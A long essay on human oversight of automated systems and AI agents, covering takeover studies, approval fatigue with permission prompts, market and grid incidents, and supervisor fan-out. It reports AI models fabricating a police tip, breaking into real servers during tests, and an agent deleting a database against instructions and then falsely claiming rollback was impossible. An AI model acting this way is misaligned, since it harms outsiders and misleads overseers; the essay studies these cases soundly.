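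In the other two trials, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was going on. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better at the levels where the computer helped choose the actions or chose them alone, including full automation. With less to do, they apparently had more time to take in the situation. One of those levels, "automated decision making", was also among the worst for recovery, so understanding a situation evidently doesn't guarantee being ready to act in it. Ten-minute trials are too short to show the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

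In the 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticized, more automation generally went with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to take over. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance averaged 0.51 across 16 experiments. Nine experiments also measured how well people did the job by hand after the automation broke down completely, and the correlation between the degree of automation and this manual performance averaged −0.34. Five of the nine found that more automation made people worse at taking over, three found essentially no relation, and one found a modest improvement.

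The Endsley and Kaber experiment is one of the three, with a correlation of 0.025. That fits its detailed results, in which recovery depended on which part of the job the student had handed over and did not steadily worsen as automation increased.

The pooled results looked much worse for the six experiments that compared automation that only supplies information with automation that also selects actions. In this group, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the experiments seem to have measured that outcome, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the practical advice is reasonable: people who may have to take over should keep making some of the decisions while the automation works. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex plants apply here too.

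### Drivers who have to take the wheel

Driving has the largest set of takeover measurements. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. It measured the time from a critical event, or from the car's request to take over, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental results was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 83 meters. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

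Some of the variation reflects what drivers chose to do. The longest times came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody had any reason to hurry. Other differences say more about attention:

| Comparison within the same studies | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds slower |
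| Doing a visual task with hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual request only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The gain from a single earlier takeover supports Bainbridge's point about practice, although some of that gain may come from the driver expecting another takeover.

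An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is too optimistic as a guide to safety. Drivers varied more in the conditions where they were slower on average, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, warn that a design based on the average leaves slower drivers with too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the meta-analysis covers how soon drivers acted, not how well. A driver who jerks the wheel after two seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who looks in the mirror first. Liang and colleagues also found that outcomes get worse when the time allowed is unnecessarily long, perhaps partly because drivers take a very early request for a false alarm.

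The car asked the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 results. Like the nuclear response times, these experiments therefore mostly measure how people respond to an alarm. They provide much less evidence about whether a person would notice a problem that the machine had missed. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, suggests that this depends on what else the driver is doing. When drivers of automated cars turned to other tasks, they were less aware of their situation than manual drivers were.

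### One dangerous command

A permission prompt interrupts a person and requires a response, as an alarm does. But a coding agent may show the same kind of prompt for a harmless command as for a disastrous one, so the person still has to detect the problem.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well people catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor ran the study for Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The 1,053 participants were paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

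Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. An automated check, which uses a classifier to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also compared the two directly, and the full breakdown follows from its figures:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

In this study, human review would have added almost nothing to the check. If the testers had also reviewed every command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

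The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the best measurement so far of what programmers call approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

The decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and they would have been careless from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. That matters because someone who rejected 5% of all prompts at random would catch 5% of the dangerous ones, which is about how well testers did late in a session.

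The testers' situation was also artificial. They were not working on their own code, so a deleted database would not have hurt them, and they may not have known which files mattered. Programmers with their own projects at stake might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and they had no deadline. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so 13.6% may be a poor estimate for everyday work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, programmers working on their own code could catch three times as large a share of dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

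### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole job. This might mean that people read plans and ignore prompts. Anthropic says the 97% approval rate for prompts suggests that many users are clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that programmers are inattentive, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfectly attentive programmer would reject those 10 and might reject a few hundred more for other reasons, such as because a command would take too long. That programmer would also approve about 97%. The evidence of inattention comes from the experiment, where everyone saw a dangerous command and most people approved it.

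The rejection rate for plans is just as ambiguous. A programmer may reject a plan because it would damage the database, but also because it uses an unfamiliar library, fixes the wrong bug or involves too much work. Most of these reasons are matters of preference, and the programmer is the authority on them. So a 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans and use them to redirect the agent, but not that they would notice a dangerous step partway through one. Researchers could test this by planting such steps in plans, as the vendor did with the prompts.

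Even if many rejections express preference, the difference between the two rates matters for supervisory control. When programmers review a plan, they are judging what the agent is trying to achieve, which they know better than the agent does. When they answer a prompt, they often have to judge whether a particular shell command is safe, and the agent may well know more about that than they do, as in Bainbridge's impossible task.

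Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Some of these users may be working in isolated environments where little can go wrong, but many have evidently decided that the prompts are not worth the interruption.

### How developers supervise agents

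Most benchmarks for coding agents reveal little about supervision because, as *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) points out, they test the agent working alone. Interviews with people who use agents at work have begun to fill this gap. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervise agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it run, and review the results afterward. Much of the effort therefore goes into preventing problems, and a study of prompts alone would miss it.

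The same developers found agent-written code hard to review and used shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and some trusted the agent to follow its plan. These shortcuts are sensible for most jobs, since nobody can read everything, but they fail when supervision matters most, such as when an agent rewrites a test to make it pass or departs from its plan. Interviews with 17 people can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are or how many errors they let through.

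In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied supervision in a computational biology laboratory. They worry that an agent's actions can drift from the user's goal and lead to altered data or deleted files. Because agents act quickly and across several systems, a small mistake can spread before anyone reviews the work. Agents often provide a trace, a record of their reasoning and actions, to help with review. But according to Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, making a trace detailed enough to be informative without overwhelming the reader is a critical unsolved problem.

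Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the attention, judgment and skill that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to write confident, simplified plans that make supervision even harder.

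Their claim combines two effects that need different evidence. People may lose attention during a long session, and they may lose skill over months or years. Anthropic's study supports the first. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Those people were doing a task with AI, not reviewing an agent's actions for danger. It seems plausible that reviewing skills fade in much the same way, since a programmer who stops writing code gets less practice at reading it, but these studies don't show that.

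Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize an action. People do seem to be adapting, but the settings data suggest they do so partly by turning the prompts off.

### Speed, volume or lost engagement?

People might fail to catch an agent's mistakes because it acts too fast, because it gives them too much to review, or because they are no longer involved enough to notice. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) expect all three problems from military agents, which they say leave operators less time to intervene, give them more to supervise and erode their understanding of the system. They don't measure how much each problem contributes,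 but the studies above allow a rough comparison.

Speed matters a great deal in driving, because the car keeps moving even when the driver isn't watching the road. But it is a poor explanation for the result on permission prompts. A prompt stops the agent until the person answers, and most people still approved the dangerous command.

The number of prompts explains part of that result. If it caused the entire drop from 17% to 5%, showing people fewer prompts would roughly triple the share of dangerous commands they caught late in a session, but they would still miss 83%. Some testers may have brought habits from months of earlier prompts, in which case the long-run effect of prompt volume is larger than the effect measured in one session.

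That leaves lost engagement as the most likely main cause, although the evidence is indirect. Drivers holding a phone react much more slowly than drivers doing a visual task with their hands free. Users question plans, which require them to consider what they want, far more often than they question single commands.

The number of prompts is also hard to separate from how carefully people read them, because with each harmless prompt people learn that reading prompts is a waste of time. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading one properly takes 20 seconds, a programmer has to read for about five and a half hours for each dangerous command. Someone who stops reading is behaving much like the student in the 1966 experiment who stopped looking at the dead dial. If the agent asked only about the 20 most suspicious commands in each thousand, and these included the dangerous one, the reading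 time would fall to under seven minutes.

An experiment could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. It could impose a ten-second pause before anyone can approve, randomly assign how many earlier prompts each person sees, and vary how many of those prompts are dangerous. If people do better with the pause, haste was part of the problem. If they do better when more of the same number of prompts are dangerous, the main problem is that they had stopped expecting danger.

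### Practice and planted errors

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who supervise agents regularly do some of the work without AI. They also suggest enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's.

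These measures might help with skill and fatigue, but they don't change how rarely a careful reader finds anything. For that, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the agent's output and checking whether the reviewer catches them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of luggage. If the output from one prompt in 50 contained a planted error, a programmer who read carefully could expect to find one every hour or so, and a run of misses would show that it was time for a break.

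Bainbridge had warned against a similar idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid some of that problem if reviewers know about them and the errors exist only on the screen, as in Anthropic's study. But reviewers spend time on problems that aren't real, and an employer could use the scores to judge people's performance, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a form of workplace surveillance.

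## When does harm come before a person can act?

A reviewer who catches an agent's mistake can help only if the damage has not happened yet or if somebody can still undo it. Nobody can repair a melted core, so nuclear operators have to act before the harm, and regulators therefore compare the time available with the time required. People who supervise AI agents can often undo the harm afterward. A programmer, for example, can restore an edited file in seconds. The definition of human control in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) covers both cases. Under that definition, people have control when they can make informed choices within an adequate time, and so get the results they want or reduce harm, now or in the future.

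A slow supervisor therefore needs at least one of two things. Either the time to harm is longer than the time the person needs to respond, or the action is reversible and the person responds before the chance to undo it runs out. For the online shop's agent, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner can respond before the harm** | The agent orders far too many boxes for delivery next month, and the owner cancels the order. | The agent schedules old logs for permanent deletion on Sunday, and the owner has until then to stop it. |
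| **The harm comes first** | A faulty update takes the website down at once, and the owner restores the previous version. | The agent emails the customer list to the wrong company. |

Once the agent has emailed the customer list, the owner can only apologize and warn the customers. Any control, such as a block on sending customer data, has to act before the email is sent.

An action's place in the table depends on the owner as well as the action. If the owner checks the agent's schedule only on Mondays, Sunday's deletion happens before the owner can respond. Even reversible actions usually cause some loss. If the owner takes ten minutes to restore the website of a shop that earns $5,000 an hour, the shop loses about $800 in sales.

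### Undoing gets harder with time

Suppose the shop takes 100 orders an hour, and at noon on Monday its agent merges duplicate customer accounts. It wrongly merges 200 pairs of accounts that belong to different people with the same name.

At 12:01 the owner can restore the noon copy of the database and lose one or two orders. By one o'clock, restoring that copy would erase 100 orders, so a programmer has to either separate the merged accounts by hand or restore the copy and re-enter the orders. By Tuesday the shop has taken 2,400 more orders, and the warehouse has sent some parcels to the wrong addresses. After a month the noon copy is probably gone, the accountant has used the merged records, and the programmer has to work out from activity logs who made each purchase. If the agent has also shortened log retention to seven days, that may be impossible.

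An action becomes harder to reverse as other people and systems build on its result. Restoring a database to its state at noon doesn't bring back a parcel that the warehouse has shipped since then. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed a version of this problem in a paper on long database transactions, which they called sagas. They broke a long job into steps and paired each step with a compensating action, such as canceling a reservation. If a later step failed, the system ran the compensating actions for the steps already completed. Compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. A refund returns a customer's money, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.

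Leaked information is the extreme case. A customer who logs in to a merged account can read a stranger's address and order history. Separating the accounts stops further reading but doesn't remove what the customer has already seen or copied. The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by changing it, but a patient can't do the same with a leaked medical record.

### Five seconds in the futures market

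On May 6, 2010, US stock indexes dropped 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The joint report of the two US market regulators traced the "flash crash" to an already nervous market and one large sale. A mutual fund company had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index), worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was programmed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. As other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. This feedback loop was unstable because the algorithm's own sales helped to raise the volume that set its selling rate.

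FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about 500 milliseconds. In that time, a trader could do little more than notice that the price had changed. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover, although the algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

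CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim, as does the fact that the original seller was still selling as prices rose. However, this is only one event, and low prices might have brought buyers back anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped mainly by breaking the cycle among the programs. A committee that advised the regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

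Pauses did less good in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers, and a few shares sold for a penny. Unlike a market-wide pause, a pause at one firm leaves the others trading without it.

That evening the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had stood at 2:40. Someone who had sold at 59% below that price got nothing back. The cancellations also hurt some people who had done nothing wrong, such as a trader who bought shares cheaply, resold them, and then had only the purchase canceled. The regulators found that some firms had stopped trading during the crash because they feared ending up in this position. The possibility of cancellation therefore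 made the crash slightly worse.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People had much longer to act at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, on August 1, 2012. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. The missed server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so customers' orders activated it when the market opened at 9:30.

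The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer received the count and ran open loop. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and about 4 million trades. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

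Knight had also received a warning. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the disused function. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Knight therefore noticed the problem too late, even though the first email arrived 89 minutes before the harm began.

Staff's first attempt to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers, which also contained the old function, began to send unwanted orders too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with everything around it, and staff had no time to check this while the firm was losing $10 million a minute.

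Forty-five minutes is longer than the half hour that British nuclear regulators allow for a person to act, but a nuclear plant has automatic systems to protect it during that time. Knight had no automatic limit to stop its orders when its total exposure grew too large, so the loss accumulated while people diagnosed the fault.

### Twenty-seven seconds on the Iberian grid

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all electric power. A panel of experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators established the sequence, in local Spanish time:

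- **12:03 to 12:22:** Power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes of several minutes. Control-room staff calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but these measures also tended to raise the voltage.
- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost about 355 megawatts of generation.
- **12:33:16 to 12:33:18:** More power plants disconnected in the south and west, which brought the known losses to about 2,000 megawatts. Voltage rose as they left, which caused further plants to disconnect.
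- **12:33:19 to 12:33:21:** The peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Relays disconnected customers automatically, and then the lines to France opened.
- **12:33:24:** The system collapsed.

The collapse took 27 seconds from the loss of the transformer. Rebuilding the Spanish transmission grid took until about four the next morning, some two thousand times as long. A blackout is reversible in that the power comes back, but the day's work is still lost, and people who depend on medical equipment at home may die before the power returns.

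The staff were alert and had acted successfully within the previous half hour. They had also looked for another conventional power plant in the south to help control voltage, but it would have needed more than an hour to start. The automatic defenses were fast enough but unsuited to the fault. Relays disconnect customers to correct a shortage of generation, but lower demand tends to push voltage up further. In such a system, people make the useful decisions hours or years earlier, when they choose which plants will run and what their automatic controls will do.

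High stakes are a good reason to require a person's approval only when the process can stop safely until the approval comes. Liu and Xu recommend the common rule that in high-risk operations AI should only support people, who make the final decision. That works for a medical diagnosis, which can wait for the doctor. But if every relay on a power grid waited for a person's decision, the grid would collapse before the person could decide.

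### Seventy-two days before anyone noticed

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was running in an automated test that asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. It had made up the sighting, and the website contained no description of the killer.

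Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder among several kinds of unintended action and says that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to the police timeline in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on October 7, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about the tip until Anthropic called, and then found it in the website's records. The website had marked it as spam, so it never reached a detective.

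Supervision of the model therefore played no part in preventing harm. If the filter had let the tip through, a detective might have read it the next morning and spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. Even then, the harm would have taken hours or days to occur, and a phone call from Anthropic on the morning of July 19 would probably have prevented it.

If the call and all the checking it required would have taken a day, halving that time would have saved twelve hours. A reliable daily check of what the model had submitted to websites would have saved more than two months. Alarms in the control room or the car help people notice a problem quickly, but without one, noticing can take up nearly all of the time needed to respond.

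A simple model shows what determines it. Suppose someone reviews an agent's records at intervals of T, and each review has a probability p of catching a given error. The error happens on average halfway between two reviews, and each miss adds another interval, so the average time to notice is:

T × (1/p − 1/2)

With a daily review that catches 89% of errors, the average is about 15 hours. If the review catches only 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, it is nearly seven days. (The testers were approving commands as they came up, so their figure is only an illustration.)

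The formula assumes that every review has a fresh chance of success, which is often too optimistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Repeating the original scan every day would not have found the fourth incident, because the scan did not include its transcripts.

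Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. At this volume, machines have to detect problems, and people have to decide what the machines look for.

Checking an action before it runs removes the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that after the false tip, Anthropic also built tools that blocked all the newly disclosed cases in testing. This test was necessary but easy, because the developers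 knew the cases in advance. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

### Undo for agents

In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEX, a system in which an agent acts first and the user then keeps the result or undoes it. GoEX is based on the idea that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code beforehand. For files and databases, it uses existing tools that save earlier versions. For a request to an online service, it looks for a second request that reverses the first, such as deleting a message the agent has just posted. If no such request exists, GoEX tries to limit the possible damage by restricting what the agent may access.

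STRATUS, which Yinfang Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, puts undo inside the agent's fast loop. Its agents repair faults in cloud services. The system checks the service's health after each attempted repair, and if it is worse than before, the system reverses the change and the agents try something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least one and a half times as many faults as earlier agents. Undo can therefore make an agent more capable as well as safer, because the agent can try repairs that might fail.

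An automatic undo responds only to harm it can measure in time. It would not reverse the web shop agent's decision to switch off the standby database, because that decision does no measurable harm until the main database fails.

The backups needed to reverse an agent's actions also have to be out of its reach. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. An owner who believed the agent would have given up. If the agent had had access to the backups, it could also have deleted them and made recovery impossible.

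Staged execution holds back an action or limits its effects until someone has had a chance to object. Gmail's "Undo Send" feature, for example, delays each email by up to 30 seconds and lets the sender cancel it before it is sent. The delay gives the sender time to spot a wrong address before any harm is done.

A company can also release a change to a small share of its customers first. Suppose a faulty update spoils one order in ten at the shop, and the owner notices after three complaints and needs two hours to fix it. If all 100 orders an hour go through the update, three go wrong in the first 18 minutes and another 20 during the repair, 23 in total. If only a tenth of the orders go through it, the total is five, but the owner takes three hours to notice. Staging reduces the damage done while a person responds, but it also delays the evidence that something is wrong.

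### Actions that leave the building

The main objection to relying on undo is that much of what agents do affects other people. Restoring a programmer's files works because the programmer controls them. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed, a model could not reach a tool on a university's website, so it found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Anthropic could have restored its own test machine to an earlier state, but that would not have undone anything on the university's server.

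When harm comes before a person can act, reversing it depends on someone else's cooperation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how an agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5. A supplier will usually cancel an order that hasn't shipped, but whoever received the PlayStation had little reason to return it. Knight needed the exchanges to cancel its trades, and they did so for only six of the 154 stocks involved.

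Some dealings between strangers can be reversed. Customers can dispute card payments, shops accept returns, and exchanges can cancel trades made in obvious error. These arrangements weaken the objection for ordinary purchases, although they mostly move the cost to somebody else. They don't help a detective who has already questioned a suspect because of a false tip, or a customer whose address is in a stranger's inbox.

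A sensible design would let agents act freely when their actions can be undone and hold actions that affect outsiders for a check, but sorting actions this way is difficult. In Anthropic's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Sending a form destroys nothing on the website, and the same click could have submitted a search for opening hours. A rule that treated every submission to an outside website as irreversible would have held the tip for a check, along with thousands of harmless searches.

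Whether it is worth delaying an agent's action for review depends on how long the action can wait. If a shop's agent answers 300 customer emails a day, holding each reply for ten minutes does almost no harm and gives a classifier, or occasionally the owner, time to catch a bad one. An agent bidding in an auction that closes in eight seconds can't wait that long, so the owner has to set a maximum bid before the auction starts.

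## How many machines can one person supervise?

A ten-minute hold on an agent's outgoing emails helps only if the shop's owner has time to check them before they go out. If the owner also has one agent doing the bookkeeping and another buying advertisements, the owner has to divide their attention among all three.

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, roboticists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple way to estimate fan-out, the number of machines that one person can keep working. It uses two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to a machine before leaving it alone again.

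Suppose each machine works for 20 minutes and then needs the person for 5. While the first machine works, the person has time to attend to 20/5 = 4 others, and then the first one needs attention again. That makes five machines:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Now suppose the machines are AI agents that become four times faster, so they need attention every 5 minutes instead of every 20. The person doesn't read or think any faster, so interaction time is still 5 minutes. The fan-out falls to 5/5 + 1 = 2.

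Faster agents help someone who supervises only one, but they don't increase total output once the person is fully occupied. The person still finishes one interaction every 5 minutes, and each interaction leads to the same amount of work. To get more done, the person needs agents that do more work per interaction, or shorter interactions.

The formula depends on what counts as working "acceptably". Jacob Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measured how a simulated robot's performance fell after the operator turned away and recovered when the operator came back. Neglect time ended when performance dropped below a level the researchers had chosen, so a stricter standard gave a smaller fan-out.

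An AI agent's neglect time ends when its work goes wrong, even if it doesn't stop to ask a question until later. An agent that misunderstands its task after 3 minutes and asks its first question after 20 has a neglect time of about 3 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds between human inputs. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures measure the time until the agent stopped, so they may greatly overstate neglect time. The intervals also vary widely, which the formula does not account for.

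### Machines that have to wait

The schedule for five machines works only if they need attention in turn. If two need it at once, one has to wait. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait when both times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 5 minutes:

| Machines | Average wait for the person | Share of time the person is busy | Fan-out after counting the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
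| 3 | 2.3 minutes | 55% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 minutes | 69% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 minutes | 80% | 2.8 |

The last column adds the wait to the interaction time in the formula, as Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, and her colleagues did for operators of several uncrewed aircraft. The corrected estimate is still above three when the person supervises three machines, but it is below four when the person supervises four. So this person can supervise at most three machines without letting them wait too long, despite being idle almost half the time.

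In 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested the correction on data from simulated missions. They counted the time an aircraft waited in the queue, the time the operator needed to reorient after switching to it, and the time it waited because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed anything. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest cause. The queueing table is too optimistic because it leaves out failure to notice.

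They also considered a highly automated system that acts unless the operator objects, like level 6 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. It should nearly eliminate the queue, since the aircraft don't stop for approval. The predicted capacity was still 36% lower than it would be with no waiting at all, because operators still lost track of what was happening.

In an earlier experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Each missile flew itself, and the operator only chose new targets. Operators with 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those with 8 or 12, and were less aware of the situation. The figure of 12 applies to that task and display, and is a poor guide to how many coding agents a programmer can handle.

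### The price of a quick answer

Designers can also raise the fan-out by shortening each interaction. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, advises users to have agents present two or three options and recommend one. Fortin, whose company sells software for managing such requests, estimates that a question takes ten minutes to answer if it sends the user to three browser tabs, but ten seconds if it comes with a recommendation. With 20 minutes of neglect time, that reduction would raise the fan-out from 3 to 121.

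Nobody can follow 121 agents, and supervisors save time partly by thinking less about each answer. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that measured the downside of this. Participants in a simulated battle had to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some saw only information about the possible pairings, such as distances. Others saw the computer's recommendations, as a ranked list, a top three or a single best choice.

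Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When the computer was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with information alone. The drop was larger when the computer was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this as over-reliance, since people who rarely see a wrong recommendation are less prepared for one.

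This suggests asking an agent for a short summary of the facts before its recommendation, at least when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Each review would then take longer than ten seconds, so one person could supervise fewer agents.

Parasuraman and colleagues also recommend adaptive automation, in which the machine takes on more of the work when the operator is overloaded and returns some when the operator is less busy. Their simulations of multi-vehicle reconnaissance supported this approach. Other researchers have objected that a machine whose role keeps changing is harder to predict, which could add to the delay that Cummings and Mitchell found most harmful.

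### A power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that this is right. This is supervisory control in the strict sense, because the car does the driving while the assistant only answers the request.

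Waymo wrote a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the power cut had caused a spike in requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A ratio like that can work on an ordinary day because the cars run into trouble at different times and places, but a power cut gives many cars the same problem at once.

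Suppose ten assistants each take a minute per request, so together they can handle ten requests a minute. If six arrive each minute, the assistants keep up easily. If a power cut doubles that to twelve, the queue grows by two every minute, and after half an hour 60 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait about six minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction, even though requests exceed capacity by only 20% and the average time per request hasn't changed.

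Waymo could hire enough assistants for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. It chose instead to reduce the number of requests with an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so they can cross dark traffic signals more decisively. In the formula, the update lengthens neglect time during power cuts, when it had collapsed. The update addresses only power cuts, so another citywide event could still cause a spike in requests.

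AI agents can also fail together. If a company's 300 coding agents all use the same login service and it goes down, all 300 may ask for help within a minute.

### Six agent hours per employee hour

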